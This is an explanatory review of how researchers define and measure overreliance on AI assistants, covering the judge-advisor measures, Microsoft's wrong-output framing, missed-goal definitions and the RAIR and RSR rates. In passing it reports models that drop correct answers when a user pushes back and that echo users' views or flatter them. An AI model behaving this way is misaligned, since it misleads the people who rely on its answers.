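# Definitions of Overreliance for Language Model Assistants

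## What overreliance meant before language models, and why the meaning was reopened

Overreliance on an AI system loosely means using its output more than one should. The idea comes from earlier research on autopilots, ship navigation and other automation, and researchers later applied it in experiments on AI systems that return one answer to one question. Language model assistants such as ChatGPT do not fit those experiments well because they reply in free text and keep up a conversation. Researchers and companies have since proposed several conflicting definitions of overreliance.

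Published definitions of overreliance disagree on whether a user can over-rely on a correct answer. Suppose a tenant asks an assistant how much notice she has to give before moving out, and it says two months. She sends the letter without checking the lease in the drawer beside her, which does require two months. She did not over-rely if the term covers only accepting incorrect outputs, but she may well have if it depends on how she came to accept the answer, because she would have sent the letter just as readily if the answer had been wrong.

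### Trust, reliance, misuse and disuse

Reliance means acting on an AI system's output. It is a behaviour, while trust is an attitude. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on how people come to depend on machines, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach her goals when she is uncertain and vulnerable. They adopted a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs about the machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this last step. An operator may trust the automation and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A person may also have little trust in a system and have to rely on it anyway, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From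 Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. The tenant relied on the assistant by sending the letter, so a questionnaire about her feelings towards it would not settle whether she relied on it too much.

The terms for relying too much or too little on automation go back to 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley distinguished misuse from disuse. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or to biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underutilization of automation, which they traced largely to false alarms. Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues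 (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a US Army report, that researchers had often found operators committing both faults. Current writing on AI mostly replaces "misuse" with "overreliance" and "disuse" with "under-reliance", the failure to use output that one should have used.

Appropriate reliance lies between the two faults and means relying on the AI when one should and not relying on it when one should not. The early definitions don't settle when one should. Parasuraman and Riley's abstract equates misuse with overreliance and gives no threshold. Lee and See go a little further, saying that misuse covers the failures that occur when people inadvertently violate critical assumptions and rely on automation inappropriately. Their definition combines a bad result with a faulty way of relying. The Royal Majesty case involved both. In the tenant's case nothing failed, though the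 way she relied may have been faulty.

### The judge-advisor experiment

Most measures of reliance on AI come from an experiment that psychologists designed to study advice between people. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual laboratory procedure. A participant called the "judge" answers a question, sees the opinion of an anonymous "advisor", then gives a revised answer, all within minutes. Judges normally have no say in whether they receive the advice. Researchers often compare the revised answer with a benchmark for good use of advice, such as giving both opinions equal weight.

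In the AI version a model takes the advisor's place. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, had 1,994 people predict the outcomes of forty real speed-dating meetings. For each meeting, the participant

1. read about the two people and predicted whether one of them would want to see the other again;
2. saw the model's prediction, a plain yes or no;
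3. kept the first prediction or changed it.

The daters had recorded their wishes at the time, so the researchers knew the right answers. They found that the accuracy they claimed for the model affected how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's, and that this effect shrank once participants had seen how the model performed. Yin and colleagues counted those changes as a measure of trust, but this report would call them reliance. The paper's title is typical of how loosely the field has used the two words.

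Researchers need the answer a participant gives before seeing the advice to tell whether the participant followed the model or already agreed with it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected this first answer.

Three plain measures come out of this design. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them:

$$\text{Agreement fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions that match the system's}}{\text{all decisions}}$$

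$$\text{Switch fraction} = \frac{\text{decisions switched to match the system's}}{\text{decisions with initial disagreement}}$$

Suppose someone answers ten questions, and her first answer matches the AI's on six of them. She keeps those six answers and switches to the AI's answer on one of the other four. Her agreement fraction is 7/10 and her switch fraction is 1/4. The agreement fraction suggests that she relies heavily on the AI, but she took its advice in only one of the four cases where it could have changed her answer. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) prefers switching as the stricter measure because agreement includes trials where the person and the model gave the same answer from the start, while switching requires an intentional act.

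The third measure, weight of advice, is for numerical estimates:

$$\text{Weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If a person estimates the distance between two cities at 400 km, is then told it is 600 km, and settles on 450 km, the weight of advice is 50/200, or 0.25. A weight of zero means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of one means they adopted it fully. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) notes that weight of advice is the only one of these measures that extends beyond discrete answers, which is useful because reliance is often partial. Lee and See had already cautioned that they treated reliance as all or nothing only to keep their discussion of misuse and disuse manageable.

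None of the three measures shows whether a person ought to have followed the advice. The single switch in the example may have corrected a mistake or introduced one. To measure overreliance, a researcher also needs to know the correct answers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses them in the simplest way. It defines the switch rate as the share of disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's prediction, and the over-reliance rate as the same share when the AI was wrong.

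### Two assumptions, and how assistants strain them

In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft synthesis of about 50 papers from 2024, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu name two assumptions that most, if not all, studies of appropriate reliance share. The first is that there is a ground truth, a known correct answer against which to score the output. The second is that an output is either fully right or fully wrong. Both hold in the speed-dating experiment, because the dater either wanted a second meeting or did not, and the model's yes or no was either right or wrong.

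An assistant's output is often only partly right. A five-day travel plan, for example, may be sound for four days but include a closed museum on the fifth. A traveller who follows the whole plan has accepted an output that is neither entirely correct nor entirely incorrect. She may also keep the route and reject the hotels. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that people accept some elements of a text and reject others, so the unit of reliance may be a word, a sentence or the general direction of an argument. They give the example of a user choosing between two options, A and B. An older model would have recommended one of them. A language model may argue for both or recommend neither, and even when it recommends A, the user may accept its argument and still choose B, which an agreement fraction counts as no reliance.

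People use the same language model assistant to fix a bug, look up a fact or get a view on whether to leave a job, and what counts as success changes with the task. Code and facts can be judged by established standards, but relationship and career advice has no agreed correct answer, and its consequences may take weeks to appear. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the few recent studies of reliance on language models have mostly had people judge factual statements true or false. Studies of that kind can still assume a ground truth, but they leave out much of what people use assistants for.

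Conversation is also hard to fit into the judge-advisor design, which needs one piece of advice and one moment of decision. A copywriter may ask for headlines, reject them all and then write one in the same style. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and Chan in which people used a language model as a ghostwriter for advertisements. The model's first drafts influenced them strongly, and their advertisements came out less diverse. The advice can also change during a conversation. Passi and colleagues describe a user who gets a correct answer about where the Taj Mahal is, asks "Are you sure?", and receives an apology and a wrong country. They also report a test in which more than 90% of a model's answers to philosophical questions matched the views that users had expressed when introducing themselves. High agreement may then mean that the model's answers moved towards the user's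 views. Newer models may do so less often, but whenever it happens, the agreement fraction wrongly counts it as the user following the model. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore propose measures that follow reliance from turn to turn.

Finally, many users have no first answer. Someone who asks for a cover letter usually has not written one, and the tenant had no opinion about notice periods before she asked. The switch fraction and weight of advice then cannot be computed, because there are no disagreements to count and no initial estimate from which to measure a shift. Agreement can still be computed, but it is necessarily complete when a person sends the letter unchanged. An experimenter can require a first answer, but this makes participants think the question through before they see the output, and whether people do that unprompted is part of what researchers studying overreliance would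 want to find out.

### Process, outcome and five definitions

When the answer key is incomplete and the first answer is often missing, a definition of overreliance must say whether the fault lies in the user's process or in the outcome. Process is what the user knew, checked and weighed before accepting an output. Outcome is whether the output was right or whether the user reached her goal. The tenant had a good outcome even though she did little to check the answer. A neighbour with the same lease might ask the same question, not read his own copy, and get the wrong answer, "one month". He would owe a month's rent despite having followed the same process. The difference between them is outcome luck, the part of an outcome that the user's process did not control.

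Experiments with known answers did not need this distinction, because luck tends to even out across many trials. In the speed-dating study, the model was right on 80% of each participant's first twenty cases, so anyone who followed it blindly would have accepted four wrong predictions, and the figures would have included those errors. A single letter to a landlord has only one outcome, good or bad, so a definition of overreliance must specify whether that outcome counts.

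Overreliance has no settled definition. Ibrahim and colleagues word it in three different ways within one paper, and the wider literature has at least five approaches. Under the wrong-output definition, overreliance is accepting an incorrect AI output. Under the missed-goal definition, it is relying on the AI and not achieving the desired outcome. A third approach compares the user's first and final answers using two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the user was wrong at first and the AI was right, and is the share of them in which she ended up right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where she was right at first and the AI was wrong, and is the share of them in which she stayed right. Under the expected-correctness definition, overreliance is relying on the AI more than the information available at the time justifies. Under the unwarranted-acceptance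 definition, it is accepting an output without adequate grounds, whether or not the output proves right.

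## Judging by results: wrong outputs accepted and goals missed

The wrong-output and missed-goal definitions depend only on results, so a researcher can apply either one without knowing how carefully the user thought.

### The wording in Microsoft's reports

Microsoft's researchers have used the wrong-output definition since 2022 and have reworded it several times. In *Overreliance on AI*, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022) reviewed about 60 papers and wrote that overreliance occurs when users "start accepting incorrect AI outputs". They were concerned with human oversight, which policymakers and practitioners were asking for and which makes users the last defence against an AI system's failures.

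The synthesis on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code, followed in March 2024. In it Passi and colleagues still describe overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs, but they add a reason why it happens: users either underestimate their own performance or overestimate the system's. Under-reliance has the opposite cause. Users ignore correct outputs because they think too highly of themselves or too little of the system. Appropriate reliance then consists of accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones, which gives four possible cases:

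| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct AI reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is incorrect** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

The names for the two good cases come from research that compares a user's first answer with her final one. But to place a user in the table, a researcher only needs to know whether the output was right and whether she accepted it.

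By September 2024, "incorrect" in the definition had become "incorrect or incomplete". In a short talk, *Fostering appropriate reliance on AI*, Vorvoreanu (2024) explained that many products carry a notice that AI-generated content might be incorrect, and people seem to have learned this. The notice does not mention that the content might be incomplete, so people may never realise that something useful is missing. For example, if an assistant summarises a homeowner's insurance policy and leaves out the exclusion for flood damage, she could check every sentence of the summary against the policy and find no error.

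Two technical reports from March 2025 deal mainly with what to do about overreliance. *Overreliance risk identification and mitigation framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) offers product teams questions for identifying the risk and three design goals for reducing it. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025) derives those goals from barriers to appropriate reliance observed in several studies, and refers readers to the earlier syntheses for an explanation of overreliance itself. Microsoft's guidance page for product builders, *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework*, gives the fullest definition, in which overreliance happens when users accept "incorrect or incomplete AI outputs", typically because the system's design makes errors hard to spot.

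All these versions define overreliance as accepting an output with something wrong with it, but the range of possible faults has grown. An incorrect output conflicts with the facts, but whether an output is incomplete depends on what the reader needs it for. The missing flood exclusion matters far more to someone who lives beside a river than to someone on the tenth floor. Microsoft's guidance page also lists correct responses that do not address what the user was asking for as possible mistakes. To apply this wider definition, a researcher needs to know the user's purpose as well as the correct answer.

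### Whether misjudgement is part of the definition

The 2024 wording leaves it unclear whether a user over-relies only if she has misjudged herself or the system. If so, accepting a wrong output for some other reason is not overreliance. If misjudgement is only an explanation of why users over-rely, then accepting any wrong output counts as overreliance.

A simple model of the decision makes the difference easier to see. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a talk on lessons from research on human-computer interaction, writes the expected value of relying and of not relying as

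$$EU(\text{rely}) = P_m R - (1-P_m)L$$

$$EU(\text{not rely}) = P_h R - (1-P_h)L$$

Here $P_m$ is the user's estimate of the chance that the model is correct, $P_h$ is her estimate of the chance that she is correct, $R$ is the reward for a right answer and $L$ is the loss from a wrong one. Subtracting the second line from the first gives $(P_m - P_h)(R + L)$, so she expects to do better by relying on the model whenever she thinks it is more likely to be right than she is. Suppose she gets 70% of a type of question right but thinks she gets only 50% right, and the model gets 60% right. Because of this misjudgement, which Passi and colleagues describe, she will rely on the model and get ten fewer answers right in every hundred.

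People can also accept errors without misjudging anything. If the same woman really gets 50% right, the model gets 90% right and she knows both figures, she will rely on it every time and accept ten wrong answers in a hundred. Misjudgement also doesn't always lead to an error. The tenant from the previous section may have believed that the assistant never makes mistakes, but the answer she accepted was correct. If a definition of overreliance required misjudgement, it would exclude those ten wrong answers, and researchers would have to find out what each user believed about herself and the system.

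Microsoft's documents suggest that misjudgement may explain overreliance but isn't part of its definition. The four-way table does not include it. The guidance page gives a different cause, poor design, and the word "typically" there allows for others. Passi and colleagues mention one, observing that generative AI produces so much text so quickly that the effort of checking it may discourage people from trying. A clerk with forty letters to send before five o'clock may know that the assistant makes mistakes and still send its drafts unchecked.

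One Microsoft page, *Appropriate Reliance Research Initiative*, describes overreliance as over-trusting AI outputs and accepting them even when they are incorrect. This combines an attitude with a behaviour, so it would exclude the clerk, who accepts outputs without much trust. However, the page outlines a research programme, and the reports behind it measure what users accept. The rest of this section therefore takes the wrong-output definition to cover any accepted error, whatever the cause.

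### The case for counting accepted errors

Read this way, the definition turns directly into a measurement. Liao writes it as a conditional probability:

$$\text{Overreliance} = P(\text{user agrees with AI} \mid \text{AI is incorrect})$$

In an experiment, Liao's version of overreliance is the number of wrong outputs a participant accepted divided by the number of wrong outputs she saw. If she sees twenty answers, five of them wrong, and accepts three of the five, her overreliance is 60%. The over-reliance rate in *Adjust for Trust* is stricter, because it leaves out cases in which the person and the system agreed from the start. Liao's version does not require participants to give their own answer first, which is an advantage with assistants. Researchers can also plant errors instead of waiting for the system to make them, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest doing this in controlled studies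 to test whether people notice when fluent text is wrong.

Accepted errors also cause much of the harm that makes people worry about overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented, and developers who deploy generated code with security holes. The judge received the false citations regardless of what the lawyers believed about the model's accuracy. Similarly, a doctor who follows a wrong diagnosis can harm the patient regardless of what the doctor believed. If oversight means catching a system's mistakes, the share of mistakes the overseer misses is a natural measure of how well oversight is working.

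A product team can use this definition without blaming users. If it finds that most users overlook a certain kind of error, it can change the design without knowing whether those users were lazy, hurried or misled.

The guidance page shows how a team might do this. The team first lists the mistakes the product can make, how often it makes them and how hard they are to detect. It then considers what happens if users accept them and which users are most at risk. Microsoft gives the example of a product whose documents may lack information needed for a business decision, and whose users are new to their jobs and know little about AI. The team imagines a headline that could result, such as one about a company losing millions after relying on faulty data from the product. It then works towards the three design goals: giving users a realistic idea of what the system can do, signalling when they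 should verify an output, and making verification easier. Finally, it tests the changes on users, for instance by measuring their accuracy and time on the task.

The framework applies only where the system bases its output on a reliable source, such as a specialist database or web search results. In those cases, someone can check the output against the source for errors. This excludes much of what people ask assistants to do, but it limits the definition to tasks where it works.

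### Agreement with wrong answers in an experiment

An experiment from 2023 shows the definition in use. Goyal, Briakou and colleagues (2023), in *What Else Do I Need to Know?*, studied how people rely on a question-answering system when they can or cannot see background information about the question. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website on which people take part in online studies, and divided them into four conditions:

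- the system's answer with no background;
- the answer with relevant background;
- the answer with background that was relevant on some questions and irrelevant on others, chosen at random;
- the answer with relevant background in which the supporting facts were highlighted.

The system answered about 76% of the questions correctly. The researchers fixed this proportion close to the system's true accuracy so that a lucky or unlucky selection of questions would not change how much participants relied on it.

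A wrong answer can look reasonable to someone who lacks one piece of background information. In an example from Passi and colleagues, a user asks for an accomplished Canadian singer and the system names Johnny Cash. A note that Cash was American would expose the mistake. The researchers report that participants without background information agreed with 61% of the system's incorrect answers, while those with it agreed with 47%, a drop in overreliance of 14 percentage points under the wrong-output definition.

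The practical effect also depends on how often the system is wrong. At 76% accuracy, it would answer 24 of every hundred questions incorrectly. Participants would accept about 15 of those wrong answers without background and about 11 with it. A team could weigh the four fewer accepted errors against the extra reading. These figures come from one study of one 2023 system, so they don't show how often users of current assistants accept errors.

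The 14-point fall does not by itself show that background helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because participants who had become more suspicious of everything would also have agreed with fewer wrong answers. Someone who rejects every output has zero overreliance but is useless as a judge of the system. Researchers therefore also have to look at agreement with correct answers, shown in the other row of the table. Passi and colleagues warn that interventions meant to make people stop and think can lower their opinion of the output and push them towards under-reliance.

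According to Passi and colleagues, the study also found that background could raise people's confidence in their own judgements even when the background was incorrect, and that highlighting parts of it did not make people more accurate. Participants in the better condition still accepted almost half of the wrong answers. We can't tell why from this rate, because it counts each accepted error the same, whether the participant read the background and misunderstood it or ignored it.

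### Why the wording persists

Passi and colleagues criticise this kind of measurement in their 2024 synthesis. They call it "outcome-graded" because it depends on whether users accepted right outputs and rejected wrong ones, and they observe that most studies use it. They conclude that it "remains ineffective for GenAI", since generated outputs may be partly correct and often have no ready answer key. They think it may be better to grade users by how correct an output could be expected to be. The four-way table on the next page still classes every output as either correct or incorrect.

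Part of the explanation must be that most of the sources Passi and colleagues were summarising had measured agreement with right and wrong outputs. If they had used another definition throughout, they could not have presented the fall from 61% to 47% as a reduction in overreliance without new experiments that recorded what the participants had reason to expect of the system.

Their verdict is also too sweeping. Goyal and colleagues used a system that answered factual questions, and they knew which answers were wrong. Tests can also reveal errors in much generated code. Outcome grading works well enough for tasks of this kind, and Microsoft's guidance covers only outputs grounded in reliable sources. Outcome grading becomes unhelpful when a user asks for a eulogy or for advice about her marriage. No one can sort eulogies into correct and incorrect ones, and adding the word "incomplete" does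 little to help.

Researchers nevertheless continue to apply the old wording to such tasks. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (October 2025) describes over-reliance as "inappropriately accepting erroneous outputs" and lists programming, law, copywriting and design among the fields where studies suggest it may occur. The wording suits the programming studies. In one that Passi and colleagues also describe, students failed to review suggestions from the coding assistant GitHub Copilot properly and accepted several incorrect ones. The wording suits copywriting much less well. The harm in Chen and Chan's ghostwriting experiment was a loss of diversity, which can occur even when no advertisement contains an error.

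The word "inappropriately" implies that a person might accept an erroneous output appropriately, which the plain wrong-output definition does not allow for. Suppose an accountant checks a generated figure against the official register and accepts it because the register contains the same mistake. Under the plain definition, she has over-relied. A manufacturer may want to count her case, since the error reached her client, but it seems unfair to describe her conduct as overreliance.

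### From the output to the user's goal

Ibrahim and colleagues respond to the lack of correct answers by moving the test from the output to what follows from it. They suggest asking whether the user achieved her goal and whether her well-being was preserved. For a given task, they propose, tentatively, that

- appropriate reliance may mean relying on the language model and achieving the desired outcome;
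- overreliance may mean relying on it and not achieving the desired outcome;
- under-reliance may mean not relying on it and not achieving the desired outcome, when only relying on it would have achieved that outcome.

Defining overreliance by missed goals has clear advantages when applied to assistants. A traveller's plan can be partly right, and nobody has to decide how many closed museums make it incorrect, because the test is whether she had the trip she wanted. The definition also works for long conversations, because a researcher can ask whether a copywriter's campaign met its aim without tracing the idea to one turn. The user does not need to have an answer of her own before consulting the assistant. The definition also covers advice that contains no false statement but still leads someone into a job she hates.

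The right time to measure the outcome depends on the task. Ibrahim and colleagues would assess factual questions immediately, but they expect the consequences of advice or planning to take days or weeks to appear. They suggest delayed follow-ups, surveys and tracking people over longer periods. An experiment that ends within minutes, like the speed-dating study, would miss these consequences.

Waiting longer to judge the result, however, gives other causes more time to affect it. Suppose a nurse asks an assistant whether to accept a post at another hospital, takes its advice and moves. She is delighted after a month, but after six months the hospital closes her ward. Judged by results, her reliance is appropriate at one month but overreliance at six, although neither her decision nor the advice has changed. Ibrahim and colleagues give no rule for when to make the final assessment, and with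 advice about careers or relationships there may be no obvious date.

The two results-based definitions can disagree in simple cases. For example, an assistant might tell a shopper that a hardware shop closes at six when it closes at eight. If she goes at five and buys the paint she wanted, she has overrelied under the first definition because she accepted an incorrect output, but relied appropriately under the second because she achieved her goal. If the assistant gives the right hours but the shop has run out of paint, she has overrelied only under the second definition, though it is hard to see what she did wrong.

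Another question is whose desired outcome should count. Liao asks whether it is appropriate to rely on a language model to write a cover letter. Job seekers want the letter to be persuasive and coherent, employers want it to be factual and transparent, and competing applicants want the process to be fair. If the assistant adds a qualification that the applicant lacks, and she leaves it in and gets the interview, she has achieved her desired outcome. The missed-goal definition therefore counts this as appropriate reliance, but the employer would be unlikely to agree. Liao calls defining a good output a "wicked problem", meaning here that stakeholders with different values may define it differently and there may be no single correct way to resolve their differences.

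Users may also want something that is bad for them. Someone who has quarrelled with his brother may hope an assistant will say the brother was to blame, and a flattering model will tell him so. If he wanted to feel vindicated, he has reached his goal. Ibrahim and colleagues count the uncritical acceptance of flattering relationship advice among the harms of overreliance, and their question about well-being is presumably meant to cover such cases. But the three clauses refer only to "the desired outcome", so a researcher would have to decide in advance whether that outcome includes well-being, and what to conclude when a user reaches a goal and is worse off for it.

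### The missing comparison

The most serious difficulty is that the overreliance clause does not require that the user would have succeeded without the assistant. A user who relied on the assistant and failed has therefore over-relied even if she would have failed anyway. The under-reliance clause does include such a comparison, since it requires that the user failed without the assistant and would have succeeded by relying on it.

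A theatre group might use an assistant to write a grant application to a fund that has already given away all its money but has not announced this, so every remaining application will fail. Judged by results, the group has overrelied, because it relied on the assistant and missed its goal. Another group writes its own application and also fails, but it has not under-relied, because the assistant could not have won it the grant either. Only the first group's choice counts as a mistake, even though nobody could have won the grant.

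Setting out what each task made possible shows how uneven the clauses are:

| What was possible | User relied on the assistant | User did not rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Success with or without the assistant | Appropriate reliance | No label |
| Success only with the assistant | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Success only without the assistant | Overreliance | No label |
| No success by any means | Overreliance | No label |

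Relying on the assistant made the user miss her goal only in the third row; in the fourth, it made no difference. Competition can put many people in the fourth row. If a hundred equally qualified applicants use an assistant to apply for one job, ninety-nine will miss their goal and count as over-relying, though most of them would have missed it even if no one had used an assistant. The table also has no name for a user who rightly chose not to use the assistant and succeeded, whereas in Microsoft's table a user who rejects a wrong output has relied correctly on herself.

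Without its comparison, the under-reliance clause would count every failure by a person who had not used a language model as under-reliance, even if a model would not have helped. The overreliance clause, as it stands, has a similar fault, because it counts everyone who relied on an assistant and failed as having over-relied. If a company improved its model and its users went on accepting everything, more of them would reach their goals and measured overreliance would fall, although nobody had become any better at deciding when to rely. The conditional rate that Liao gives does not fall merely because the model makes fewer errors. As long as the model makes some errors, a user who accepts everything scores 100%.

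An obvious fix is to count reliance as overreliance only when the user misses a goal they would have reached without relying on the assistant. The theatre group and most of the ninety-nine applicants would then no longer count as overrelying. The new clause would match the under-reliance clause and keep the original's advantage of not requiring a correct output. But applying it would require knowing what would have happened if the user had not relied on the assistant, and deciding what "not relying" means for that user. An applicant might otherwise have written the application herself, paid a consultant or given up.

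Researchers already make such comparisons for groups. Passi and colleagues describe a practical standard under which reliance is appropriate when people and the AI perform better together than either would alone. Ibrahim and colleagues mention studies that compare the joint result with what people achieve unaided. For open-ended tasks, researchers can give the assistant to a random half of the participants and compare how many in each half reach the goal.

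Such an experiment measures an average effect and provides little information about who over-relied. Suppose 60% of the people with the assistant reach their goal and 50% of those without it do, so the assistant helped on balance. Under the original missed-goal definition, the 40% who relied on it and failed all over-relied. Under the repaired definition, the share who over-relied could be anywhere from 0%, if all of them would have failed without the assistant, to 40%, if all of them would have succeeded. The share can't be determined from the two success rates because no participant did the same task both with and without the assistant. For a question with a known answer, an experimenter can get closer to identifying who over-relied by asking each person to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation.

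## Comparing the user's first answer with the final one: relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

The wrong-output definition counts every incorrect output a user accepts, even when the output only repeats a mistake the user had already made. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed leaving those cases out. They use the judge-advisor design, in which a person answers, sees the AI's answer and then answers again, and they score only the questions on which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. From these questions they calculate two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

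### Agreement as mere overlap

Researchers often measure appropriate reliance by how often people follow correct advice and how often they reject incorrect advice. Schemmer and colleagues object that people who follow correct advice may already have thought what the AI recommends. For example, a pharmacist who knows that two drugs interact may read the same thing from an assistant and warn her customer. She would have given the warning anyway, so her agreement doesn't show that she can tell good advice from bad.

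The same applies to errors. If the pharmacist already believed, wrongly, that the drugs were safe together, and the assistant said the same, she has accepted an incorrect output that did not change her mind. Schemmer and colleagues think it matters ethically whether an AI convinced someone to accept its wrong answer or made the same mistake as someone who could not have solved the problem alone.

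The measure is meant for tasks in which people can detect at least some of the AI's errors. If the errors are random, a person who wants to be right as often as possible should always follow either their own judgment or the AI's advice, whichever is more accurate on average. Judging each case separately helps only if some errors are systematic, so that a person with the right knowledge can recognise them.

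### Eight cases, four of them scored

The first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how the wrong-output definition and Schemmer and colleagues classify each one. The last column gives the number of questions of each kind in the example below.

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Wrong-output definition | Schemmer and colleagues | Questions in the example |
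|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | 50 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not scored | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | 4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance, or overreliance | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance, or under-reliance | 6 |
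| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not scored | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance | Not scored | 10 |

Schemmer and colleagues do not score the four combinations in which the AI confirms the first answer, for two reasons. When all three answers are the same, an observer cannot tell whether the person relied on the AI or on herself. When the final answer differs from the other two, the researchers doubt that this counts as reliance. For example, a person who first judges a review genuine, sees the AI agree, and then correctly calls it fake has not relied on the AI's answer or on her own first one.

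The four remaining combinations give the two rates:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer wrong, AI right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases with first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right}}{\text{cases with first answer right, AI wrong}}$$

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) both run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Schemmer and colleagues call the pair (RSR; RAIR) the "appropriateness of reliance" and plot it as a point in a square. The best point is (1; 1), but they expect it to remain theoretical because nobody can detect random errors.

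Under this approach, overreliance means switching from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and its rate is 1 − relative self-reliance (RSR). For yes-or-no questions, this rate equals the over-reliance rate in *Adjust for Trust*. The rate of under-reliance is 1 − relative AI reliance (RAIR).

Neither rate means much alone, because a person who always switches to the AI's answer has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who never switches has the reverse. If someone switches in the same share $s$ of disagreements whether the AI is right or wrong, then on yes-or-no questions her RAIR is $s$ and her RSR is $1-s$, so the two add up to 1. A sum above 1 means that she switched more readily when the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues don't add the rates together, but the sum helps in reading their results. The decision-theoretic measures in the next section, reliance loss and discrimination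 loss, separate how much people rely on the AI from how well they choose when to rely on it.

### One hundred questions

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with an AI's help. On 50 of them she and the AI are both right at first, and she keeps her answer. On 10 she is right and the AI is wrong, and she keeps her answer on 4. On 30 she is wrong and the AI is right, and she switches on 24. On the last 10 both are wrong, and again she keeps her answer. Her rates are

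$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{24}{30} = 0.80 \qquad \text{RSR} = \frac{4}{10} = 0.40$$

The sum is 1.20, so she distinguishes good advice from bad, though not very well. When she disagreed with the AI, she switched to 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones.

She over-relied on 6 of the 10 wrong outputs included in the measure. But the AI gave 20 wrong outputs in all, and she accepted 16 of them: the 6 that changed her mind and the 10 that matched her own mistakes. Her overreliance is 60% by Schemmer and colleagues' measure and 80% under the wrong-output definition. A manager tracking how many of the AI's mistakes get past her needs the count of 16, while a designer studying how often the AI led her to abandon a right answer needs the count of 6.

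The two rates also don't show directly whether she relies on the AI too much overall. To judge that, Schemmer and colleagues use the practical standard mentioned in the previous section, under which she must perform better with the AI than either would alone:

$$P_{\text{human with AI}} > \max(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{AI}})$$

Here $P$ stands for performance. The user starts with 60 right answers, the AI has 80, and she finishes with 78, so she doesn't meet this standard. They also express the comparison with the AI in terms of the two rates. If nothing changes in the cases where both gave the same first answer, the person beats the AI only when

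$$\text{RSR} \times IA > (1-\text{RAIR}) \times CA$$

where $IA$ is the number of cases in which she was right and the AI wrong, and $CA$ is the number in which she was wrong and the AI right. In the example, the left side is 0.40 × 10 = 4 and the right side is 0.20 × 30 = 6. Standing by her first answer saved her from 4 of the AI's errors but cost her 6 of its correct answers. She would have done better to accept everything, which would have given her 80 right answers, although an RSR of 0.40 taken by itself suggests that she should rely on the AI less. The low rate rests on 10 questions and the high one on 30, and the pair (0.40; 0.80) does not include those numbers.

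### How Microsoft restated the measures

In their 2024 synthesis for Microsoft, Passi and colleagues adopted the terms "correct AI reliance" and "correct self-reliance" from Schemmer and colleagues but changed their meanings. In their version, correct AI reliance includes cases in which the user was already right and the AI agreed with her. They measure it as the percentage of correct outputs that users agree with, and correct self-reliance as the percentage of incorrect outputs that users disagree with.

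Applied to the hundred questions, these measures give

$$\text{Agreement with correct outputs} = \frac{50+24}{80} = 92.5\%$$

$$\text{Disagreement with incorrect outputs} = \frac{4}{20} = 20\%$$

The corresponding RAIR and RSR were 80% and 40%. The user appears better at accepting good advice than her RAIR indicates, because the simple acceptance rate includes the 50 questions she would have got right anyway. She appears worse at resisting bad advice than her RSR indicates, because the simple rejection rate includes the 10 questions on which she and the AI made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues designed their measure to exclude these overlaps.

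The restated self-reliance measure also doesn't fit its definition. Passi and colleagues describe correct self-reliance as rejecting incorrect advice after starting with a correct answer, but they measure it over all cases of incorrect advice. The ten questions on which the user and the AI were both wrong therefore lower her score, although she had no correct answer to keep.

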